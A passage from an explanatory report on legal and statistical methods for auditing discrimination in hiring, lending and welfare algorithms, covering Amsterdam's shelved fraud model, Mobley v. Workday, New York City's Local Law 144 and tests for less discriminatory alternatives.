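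"Positive" here means flagged, so a false positive is a needless investigation. The city wanted to equalize what it called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It is related to the false positive rate by

false positive share = FPR × (1 − p)

where p is the share of the group whose applications deserve investigation. For the original model, the choice of measure determined which group appeared worse off.

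| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation. The city calculated its false positive shares over all applications in each group, including those that deserved investigation. Even if these shares had been exactly equal, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one.

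The gap was wider between Western and non-Western nationalities, with non-Western applicants almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the city retrained the model with different weights on past cases. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that caseworkers had labelled worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. The retrained model had almost equal false positive shares for the two groups.

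But the groups now differed more in how often a flag was wrong. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and that gap widened too. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

The city was optimistic before it tried the model on live applications. In the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, its public description of the system, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry dates the pilot to April through July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August.

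In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. The city had hoped to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated, but investigations increased and uncovered problems about as often as before. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the system.

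One cause was probably the training data. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. When the base rate changes and nothing else does, a score's odds change in proportion:

live odds = training odds × (live base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27. If the base rate falls from 50% to 7%, the odds fall to about 0.10, or a 9% chance that the application deserves investigation. This estimate is rough because caseworkers' flags are not a true base rate, but it suggests the cutoff was far too low for live applications.

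A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports points out that the cutoff would not explain why the bias reversed. Nobody has established the reason. Chance may have contributed, because a pilot of a few months produces few cases for some groups. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the city ran the newsroom's tests itself for privacy reasons and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

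### When the applicants change

A model can also pass at launch and fail later, even if nobody touches it. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 40% of those with a short one. A group's approval rate is then

s = 0.80 × w + 0.40 × (1 − w)

where w is the share of the group with a long history. At launch, w is one half in both groups, and the bank approves 60% of each. The bank then advertises to first-time borrowers, and most of those who respond belong to group B. Once only a tenth of B's applicants have a long history, B's approval rate is 44% and the impact ratio is 0.73.

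The bank treats each kind of applicant exactly as before. If people with the same history also repay at the same rate as before, a calibrated score stays calibrated, so a bank that monitored only calibration would notice nothing.

Narla tested a monitor that adds up small excesses over time. At each check, it takes the gap in selection rates, subtracts 11 percentage points and adds the remainder to a running total. It raises an alert when the total passes 10 points. A steady gap of 13 points adds two points each time, so the alert comes at the sixth check. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated drift, in which the gap moved 60% of the way back to its original size, so the results don't show whether it works on real applicants.

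The monitor's threshold also fits the law poorly. The selective employer in the earlier example has a gap of only about six points, so it would never trigger an alert, even though its impact ratio is 0.37. An employer that selects few applicants should monitor the ratio as well.

Retraining and software updates can cause the same problem. Arnold & Porter explain that Colorado's new act requires developers to notify deployers of updates and modifications. A bank could test the model again when it receives such a notice, but the act doesn't require this.

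### *Mobley v. Workday*

A developer controls a model's design and training data, while the deployer controls the cutoff, the job and the recruitment. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on how to divide responsibility between them. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained why a vendor can be liable. Federal discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and the plaintiff alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. Lin gave the example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know what it does. If vendors could not be liable as agents,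 it appeared that nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination.

The ruling does not cover all software. Lin relied on the allegation that Workday's tools took part in decisions and did not just apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". A program that rejects applicants without a driving licence because the employer set that rule would probably fall outside the ruling. Employers that use Workday's tools still cannot escape liability by delegating their hiring.

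The next dispute was whether applicants to different employers could sue together. The plaintiffs' age claim covered people over 40 who had applied to many employers through Workday. One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday argued that customers could switch its features on or off and use or ignore the results. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) nevertheless allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants and invite them to join. Lin reasoned that, however much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations, the applicants shared the central question of whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40.

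Lin ruled on two more of Workday's objections in 2026. In March she held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment (Reuters, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

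On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They say more than 356 million applications were submitted through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing on both motions is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

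According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not record it. Workday adds that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This last point is weaker than it looks, because people join a case like this after employers reject them, so their accounts would be similar whether or not the software had any effect.

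Judging by the three invented employers, each side is partly right. If a tool lowers older applicants' scores by half a standard deviation everywhere, the plaintiffs can use the same evidence to prove that disadvantage for everyone. But the tool's effect on selection differs greatly between an employer that interviews 90% of applicants and one that interviews 10%. The justification for using the tool may differ too, because a skills match could predict performance in one job and not another. If the tool's effect on scores also varies by job posting or customer, Workday's case for separate trials becomes much stronger.

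Enforcement depends largely on private plaintiffs because the EEOC has stopped investigating charges based only on effects. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that private lawyers have been reluctant to bring large hiring cases because they are expensive and victims are hard to identify. Most of Workday's customers are therefore unlikely to face a similar lawsuit soon.

### Local cutoffs, separate models and human review

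Developers and deployers can adapt a model to local conditions in several ways, each of which helps with different problems.

| Response | Legal problem it helps with | Statistical problem it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, local cutoffs | Fitting the cutoff to each job or loan | Different costs of mistakes | Low impact ratios at selective employers; gaps between places |
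| Separate models by place or use | Showing that the score suits each job | Inputs that predict differently in different places | Small samples and many more models to test |
| Human review | Duties to reconsider decisions | Mistakes about particular people | Disparities in the scores; reviewers' own biases |

A local cutoff here is the same for everyone in a place, regardless of race or sex. It would help an employer whose current cutoff is higher than the job requires, but it can't do much for one with ten jobs and 100 applicants. That employer could use the score only to reject the lowest-scoring fifth or so and choose among the rest by other means, but under *Teal* each later stage could be challenged separately.

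Local cutoffs can also produce a disparity across a whole company. Suppose a bank approves 70% of applicants from both group A and group B in one city, and 40% of both in another. If 800 of A's 1,000 applicants live in the first city and 800 of B's 1,000 live in the second, the bank approves 64% of A overall and 46% of B. The impact ratio is 1.0 in each city but 0.72 for the whole bank. A court would have to decide which comparison to use, and the bank would need a good reason for the stricter cutoff.

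Separate models make most sense for different jobs, since a trucking company has little reason to score drivers and accountants the same way. They make less sense for many small branches. Dividing 10,000 records among 25 branches leaves 400 each, which makes the sampling error in each branch's rates five times as large. A group that makes up 5% of applicants would have 20 people per branch. With 20 comparisons at each branch, an auditor would have to interpret 500 impact ratios. Location can also stand in for race, and Illinois prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for it.

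Human review reduces disparities less than its popularity in legislation suggests. Suppose the selective employer's reviewers overturn a tenth of the rejections in each group. Selection rates rise to 19% in group A and 13% in group B, and the impact ratio rises from 0.37 to 0.70. The employer still fails the four-fifths rule and has more than twice as many people to interview. If the reviewers favoured group B to close the rest of the gap, they would risk a disparate treatment claim.

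According to the Algorithm Register, Amsterdam had one employee check each flag, a second investigate and a third make the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. Such checks can prevent a wrongful refusal of benefits, but they come after the flag, so they did not stop the model from wrongly flagging more women than men. The reviews did give the city the evidence to discover this disparity.

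### Do any two laws command opposite results?

Two laws conflict if no model could satisfy both. If one law is only stricter than the other, a model that meets the stricter law will also meet the other. Most differences between the laws now in force are differences in strictness. For example, Illinois prohibits AI hiring tools with discriminatory effects, while Texas requires proof of intent, so a model is lawful in both states if it has no unjustified discriminatory effects and nobody built or used it with intent to discriminate.

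European law allows some preferences that Title VII may forbid. Since these preferences are generally optional, a developer can usually comply with both by leaving them out. A 2022 EU directive on company boards comes closest to an exception. It generally requires large listed companies with too few women or men on their boards to prefer the underrepresented sex when two candidates are equally qualified. An American employer that applied the same tie-break in ordinary hiring would risk a Title VII claim. But the two laws cover different appointments, so a developer could switch the tie-break on for board appointments under the directive and off for hiring under Title VII.

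The FTC's objection to Colorado's new act does not establish conflicting legal requirements either. The act does not require anyone to falsify a score, and the FTC's policy is still a proposal.

The most serious tension is within Title VII. An employer can generally avoid the dilemma New Haven faced in *Ricci* by testing a model before anyone applies. But Title VII's requirements could contradict each other if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view of switching models to narrow a racial gap.

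Where laws differ, the strictest may apply more widely than a developer expects. Workday argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. At a hearing in June 2026, Lin called the argument "odd" because it seemed to subject the company to the laws of every state and of other countries (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). She then ruled that Workday could be liable under California law for such applicants because it allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. If other courts agree, California developers will have good reason to build to the state's standard for all their customers.

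## What should a legally coherent audit measure?

A legally coherent audit should gather evidence for all three steps of a disparate impact case: the disparity, the firm's justification and the possible alternatives. Many audits cover only the disparity. Such an audit of the hypothetical lender would report an impact ratio of 0.83 for Model 1 and 0.67 for Model 2, and most readers would prefer Model 1. They would not learn that Model 1's 100 extra loans to group B all end in default, or that a third model might match Model 2's accuracy with a ratio of 0.82.

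### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, which makes it the best test of a law that requires only metrics. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using this software in the city without a bias audit and certain notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online.

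The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. These ratios compare selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group scoring above the overall median if it scores them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.4 and comply fully. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance or whether a fairer tool exists.

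The median measure can be badly misleading. The three employers in the previous section buy the same score but use different cutoffs, and their impact ratios are 0.87, 0.62 and 0.37. With equal numbers of applicants from each group, 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above the overall median, so all three employers would publish a ratio of 0.67. Pooling customers' data can be even more misleading. If the developer pooled data from equal numbers of applicants to the most lenient and the most selective employer, the ratio would be 0.82, although the selective employer's own ratio is 0.37. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits with metrics that do not match how employers use the tools, and with unclear pooling.

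Researchers collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Most of the audits reported no violation of the four-fifths rule, but when the researchers allowed for applicants whose race or sex was unknown, they found that many of the tools could have been violating it.

The small number of audits doesn't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool qualifies if its output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer that treats a score as one of several equally weighted factors can reasonably decide it is exempt, and an outsider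 can't distinguish it from an employer that ignores the law.

The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or part of it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. An audit of the whole process could miss a disparity at one stage that is unlawful under *Teal*.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,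 NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Because all 32 companies had published audits, reviewing them could not identify employers that had published none.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, and did not commit to fully investigating the ones the comptroller had identified. DLA Piper may therefore be premature in warning employers to expect stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

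### Why a longer checklist cannot certify fairness

Requiring more metrics to address these gaps would not be enough to certify that a model is fair. In May 2026 Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite checklist of metrics can do this. They named the result the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan, "gotta catch 'em all".

Suppose half of each group has a long credit history and half has a high income. An auditor who compares the groups on each feature separately finds no difference. But in group A the people with long histories are the ones with high incomes, while in group B they are the ones with low incomes. A lender that required both would approve half of group A and nobody in group B. The auditor could also compare the share of each group that has both, but with more features there would be more combinations to check.

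The proof describes the difference between the groups as a vector, δ, which is zero only if their data are identical. Each criterion is also a vector, v, and the gap that an auditor finds is

gap = v · δ

A gap of zero means v is at right angles to δ. If every criterion on the list has a gap of zero but the groups still differ, the auditor can always construct another criterion that fails by choosing a v in the same direction as δ.

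The theorem assumes that the two groups' data differ in some way and that no finite list of comparisons is always enough to describe the groups completely. The second condition holds for continuous measures such as income, but not in the example, which has only four types of applicant. There, three comparisons (long history, high income and both) would settle whether the groups are identical. Matsui Smola and Smola's framework covers yes-or-no outcomes and excludes definitions of fairness that concern individuals or causes.

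Tolerances do not avoid the problem. If an auditor checks m independent criteria and each gap is at most ε, some other criterion must still fail whenever the length of δ exceeds √m × ε. But the remaining difference can be small in practice. On the COMPAS data, it became too small to measure after the two best criteria. These captured most of the variation in the data, so an auditor who checked two familiar legal metrics could not expect the same result.

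The theorem has narrower implications for a legal audit than its name suggests. Discrimination law does not require groups to have identical data, and the criterion that fails may concern a detail the model never uses. Once a lender has fixed its cutoff, an auditor can directly compare two groups' approval rates. But a developer that sells a score to many customers cannot rely on a test at one cutoff, because equal approval rates at one cutoff do not guarantee equal rates at others. An auditor can therefore certify a specific finding about specific decisions, but should refuse to certify that a model is "fair" or "bias-free".

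Matsui Smola and Smola also derived a limit that helps an auditor evaluate the excuse that a disparity was unavoidable. For yes-or-no decisions, in either group,

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

where the error rates are the true and false positive rates. Model 1 is exactly at the limit, since 0.10 + 0 = 0.20 × 0.50. For Model 2, the left side is 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.37, while the right side is at most 0.20 × 0.67 = 0.13. Different base rates therefore do not explain most of Model 2's gaps, although the lender's data may not be good enough to build a model that closes them.

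### An audit in three steps

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) places the three steps of a disparate impact case on one chart. The first step determines the model's disparity, shown on the horizontal axis, and the second determines its prediction error, shown on the vertical axis. At the third step, the plaintiff looks for a feasible model with less disparity and no more error.

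An audit that follows this order would first report each group's selection rate at each stage, and the number of people each rate is based on. It would then document the model's validity by stating what outcome the model predicts, why the firm needs to predict it, and how well the scores match that outcome in each group. Finally, it would report which alternatives the firm tried and how they performed. Black and colleagues found that testing was routine at firms under federal supervision, so lenders already collect much of this evidence.

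The auditor should also investigate what caused the disparity, because different causes raise different legal questions. The abstract in *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) distinguishes a discriminatory rule written into the code, a pattern the model learned from skewed data, and an untested design choice. The first falls under disparate treatment law and the second under disparate impact law. The third fits a less developed theory that firms have a duty to investigate.

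Group statistics do not identify which decisions the cause of a disparity affected. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes rescoring each applicant with protected traits and their close proxies set to the values of the advantaged group. If the decision changes, a person reviews it. In a test on census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people counted as harmed. That result is partly circular, because Barach used the same rescoring to define harm. The method also misses any proxy the auditor did not list. It is more useful for investigating a known disparity than for showing that none exists.

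### Testing whether a model could be fairer

At the third step, an auditor needs to know whether a promising alternative is really better or just did well by chance. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a test for this. Its starting assumption is that nobody can make the current model fairer without making it less accurate for at least one group. The auditor then tries to disprove that assumption:

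1. Divide the records at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to build a candidate model, by any method.
3. Use the second half to test whether the candidate is more accurate for group A, more accurate for group B, and has a smaller disparity. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of such a strong result if there were no real improvement. Keep the largest of the three.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, and take the median of the p-values.
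5. For a 5% significance level, conclude that the model can be improved if the median is below 0.025.

Keeping the largest p-value means the candidate has to pass all three tests. An auditor can also require a minimum improvement, such as a 20% smaller disparity. That matters because courts disagree about whether to consider practical significance, meaning the size of an effect. Auerbach and colleagues cite a 2017 tally of federal appeals courts in employment cases, in which six considered it, three opposed doing so, and three had no clear precedent.

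They applied the test to the hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Their data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients, and each model selected about 3% of them for extra care. They measured accuracy by how many chronic conditions the selected patients had, and disparity by the difference between the groups' averages. The table shows results from the first of their seven random divisions of the data.

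| Average chronic conditions among selected patients | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate model |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.33 | 7.44 |
| White patients | 5.14 | 7.35 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.09 |

Auerbach and colleagues found strong evidence (median p-value 0.0001) that a model could cut the disparity by up to 64% without becoming less accurate for either group. An operator could therefore hardly argue that the original disparity was necessary to identify sick patients.

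Two measurement choices limit what a court could conclude from this result. Auerbach and colleagues measured disparity as a difference in how sick the selected patients were, whereas the first step of a case usually concerns how often each group is selected. And when they measured accuracy by the cost of the selected patients' care, they could no longer establish an improvement. Whether the test finds an improvement therefore depends on what the programme is for, and a judge would have to decide that before anyone ran the test.

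A negative result is also ambiguous, because the auditor may have had too few records or searched badly.

### What an outside auditor needs

Auerbach and colleagues' test requires individual records with outcomes, which a rejected applicant rarely has. To test a large model, the applicant would also need enough computing power to train an alternative. Cen and colleagues propose estimating whether a better model exists without training one of the same size.

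They want to find the frontier, meaning the lowest prediction error that any model can reach at each level of disparity. They derived a formula for an upper limit on that error and turned it into a scaling law, which predicts how the frontier moves as models and datasets grow:

error(Δ) = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + h(Δ)

Here Δ is the gap in selection rates (or in average scores, if the model's output is a probability), N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of training records. The last term gives the frontier its shape. With a = C₇ − Δ and b = 1 − a, it simplifies to

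h(Δ) = C₅ × {C₆ × [a/(2b) − ln b] + (1 − C₆) × [b/(2a) − ln a]}

Because N and D do not appear in h, a bigger model or dataset lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape. The auditor can therefore train small models, estimate the seven constants from them, and insert the size of the disputed model. If that model's disparity is far above the frontier at the same error, a less discriminatory alternative probably exists.

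This would require the defendant to provide test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D. The auditor would not need the model. Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough, one for each constant, although more would be better.

The experiments used 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. For each model size, they covered 100 settings of a fairness penalty, with three models trained at each setting, far more than the minimum of seven. In one fit, the size terms were 55 × (N^−0.7 + D^−0.5), so increasing N from 1,000 to 10,000 would lower the predicted error by about 0.35 at every level of disparity. The predicted curves followed the measured frontiers closely but not perfectly, even though the artificial data broke one of the theory's assumptions.

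This is promising but not yet strong enough to decide a lawsuit. The experiments varied model size but not the amount of data, and used no real applicants. Several sets of constants fitted the same results well and could give different predictions for a much larger model. Cen and colleagues describe their method as conservative, because the models an auditor finds are never better than the true frontier. But they suggest that an auditor might choose a curve that lies entirely below those models. A defendant's expert would certainly object, because that would make the disputed model look worse.

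For now, the method's most realistic use is to persuade a judge to order the defendant to hand over more data. Cen and colleagues suggest this as a fallback if a court does not accept the prediction as proof.

### Missing data and manipulation

An audit can follow the right legal steps and still mislead if the records are incomplete. Suppose the lender asks applicants to state their group, and 200 of the 600 rejected applicants in group B leave the question blank. The remaining records show approval rates of 60% in A and 50% in B, so the impact ratio appears to be 0.83 when it is actually 0.67. An auditor who knew only that 200 rejected applicants had not answered could calculate a range for the ratio, from 0.67 if all 200 belonged to B to 1.0 if all 200 belonged to A.

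Local Law 144 requires auditors to report how many people they left out because their group was unknown. Its rules do not let auditors guess race from names, though many lenders do so. Leaving people out distorts the result if those who don't answer fare differently from the rest, and guessing puts some people in the wrong group. The auditor should report the range of results possible given the missing data, along with the headline figure. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes a standard with nine required fields, the first three of which cover what the audit compared. It argues that regulators usually see only the report, so they cannot review anything it omits.

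Outcomes are also missing for everyone the lender rejected. Without assumptions about those outcomes, Model 2's true positive rate could be anywhere from 55% to 100% in group A and from 35% to 100% in group B. This is another reason Cen and colleagues prefer selection rates to error rates.

The lender could learn more by approving a few rejected applicants at random. If it lent to 50 people in group B who scored 30%, it could estimate their repayment rate to within about 13 percentage points. But if a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the lender would lose about 90 units on the experiment, almost half of Model 2's profit of 200. It would lose less by testing people just below the cutoff.

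Firms and auditors can also manipulate an audit by picking the data or model that gives the best-looking result, which is called discrimination-hacking or D-hacking. Suppose Model 2's lender tests ten separate months, each with 100 applicants from each group. The true ratio is 0.67, but each month has about a one in ten chance of producing 0.8 or higher, so the lender has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one month that passes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that Local Law 144 lets employers exclude particular periods if they disclose it. A safer rule would fix the period before anyone sees the results.

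The median in Auerbach and colleagues' test protects against the opposite kind of manipulation, by someone who wants to prove discrimination. If the test used only one division of the data and a 5% significance level, a claimant who secretly tried ten independent divisions would have a 40% chance of a false finding. With seven divisions and the median rule, a false finding would require at least four of them to pass a 2.5% test, which would happen about once in 78,000 attempts if they were independent. Divisions of the same data are not fully independent, so the real protection is weaker. The median also does not stop a firm from making a deliberately poor search for alternatives, so the auditor or court should approve the search method in advance.

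Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. They recommend a central archive and a standard format for audits. An archive would also let regulators check whether a firm's ratios improved after it found a problem.

### Credit for testing, technical standards and consumer law

Few firms will look hard for disparities if the results can only be used against them. Lawmakers can encourage testing by offering a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it follows a set procedure, or by letting judges give credit for good testing. Colorado's repealed 2024 law was close to a safe harbour, since it presumed a firm had used reasonable care if it followed the law's requirements. Connecticut treats bias testing as a mitigating factor. California's employment regulations make testing relevant to a claim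 or defence, along with its quality, how recent it is and how the employer responded to the results.

Treating an audit as a mitigating factor suits disparate impact law better than a safe harbour does. A safe harbour based on a metric could protect an employer that passed the four-fifths rule with a useless test, or one that found an equally good, fairer model and ignored it. If the audit is a mitigating factor, the judge can consider what the employer did after it. The drawback is that an employer does not know in advance how much credit it will receive.

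In Europe, technical standards could give developers partial legal protection. If a developer follows a standard that the European Commission has officially recognized under the AI Act, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias, which could specify how to test data and record the results. But the presumption would apply only to the AI Act. A rejected applicant could still claim indirect discrimination under the equality directives, and the developer could not satisfy the proportionality test with a certificate alone.

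A different kind of audit could draw on American consumer laws against unfair and deceptive acts or practices (UDAP). Under these laws, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Some regulators have treated this as another version of disparate impact, but *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a separate test because it weighs harms against benefits.

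For Model 2, an unfairness audit might start with the 200 good borrowers the lender rejects (120 in group A and 80 in group B). The lender would reply that its rejections prevent 800 defaults, which helps keep loans affordable for others. A disparate impact audit would start with the gap in approval rates and would not normally weigh these totals. A practice could therefore pass all three steps of the disparate impact test and still fail the unfairness test. But nobody has settled what counts as a substantial injury from an algorithm's decision, or how to compare it with the benefits.

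The Federal Trade Commission first used its unfairness power against discrimination in a case against Passport, a group of car dealers. It has since renounced cases based on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to add discrimination to its unfairness examinations, but a court struck down the change in 2023 and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. That leaves the fifty states, which all have similar laws that consumers can sue under, although seven exclude most lenders and 21 exclude insurance companies.

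### A specimen audit of Model 2

Suppose the lender has retrained Model 2 a total of 113 times, as in the earlier stopping-rule example. The best alternative approves 600 people in group A and 450 in group B, and gets 79% of decisions right, compared with 80% for Model 2. An audit of Model 2 could then record the following.

| Item | Finding | Can a number settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict repayment in order to approve or reject loans | No. A court decides whether the need is legitimate |
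| People counted | 1,000 applicants from each group, with no group data missing | Partly. Choosing the right comparison pool is a legal judgement |
| Disparity | Approval rates of 60% and 40%; impact ratio 0.67, with a 95% range of 0.61 to 0.73; gap of 8.9 standard deviations | Yes, for the size of the gap |
| Cause | One cutoff for everyone; fewer people in B receive high scores | No. A court decides which practice caused the gap |
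| Validity for approved borrowers | 80% repay in each group | Yes |
| Validity for rejected applicants | Predicted repayment of 30% or 10%, untested | Only after the lender collects outcomes |
| Quality of the target | Repayment records, checked for errors that differ by group | No. Someone must decide whether the records measure what the lender needs |
| Error rates | If the predictions are right, true positive rates of 0.80 in both groups and false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.13 | No. The law sets no standard for them |
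| Search for alternatives | 113 models; the best narrows the gap from 20 to 15 points | Partly. A stopping rule covers only the method the lender repeated |
| Performance of the best alternative | One percentage point less accurate | No. A court decides whether it serves the lender's need well enough |
| Use of race or sex | Only to measure gaps and compare models | No. The law on choosing a model for its smaller gap is in dispute |
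| Model version and dates | Recorded, with a new test after each update | Yes |

The row on performance requires a legal judgement about whether the two models are equally effective, and the answer can depend on the measure used. A plaintiff would say they are, because the alternative is only one percentage point less accurate. But of the 50 additional people the alternative approves in group B, only 15 repay. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the lender's profit falls from 200 to 110. The auditor should report both the accuracy loss and the fall in profit, and explain the assumptions about costs, because a court that saw only one figure could easily reach a different decision.

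The alternative's impact ratio is 0.75, so it would still fail the four-fifths rule. It can still qualify as a less discriminatory alternative, which only has to reduce the disparity. An auditor who screened out every model below 0.8 would discard it before a judge could consider it.
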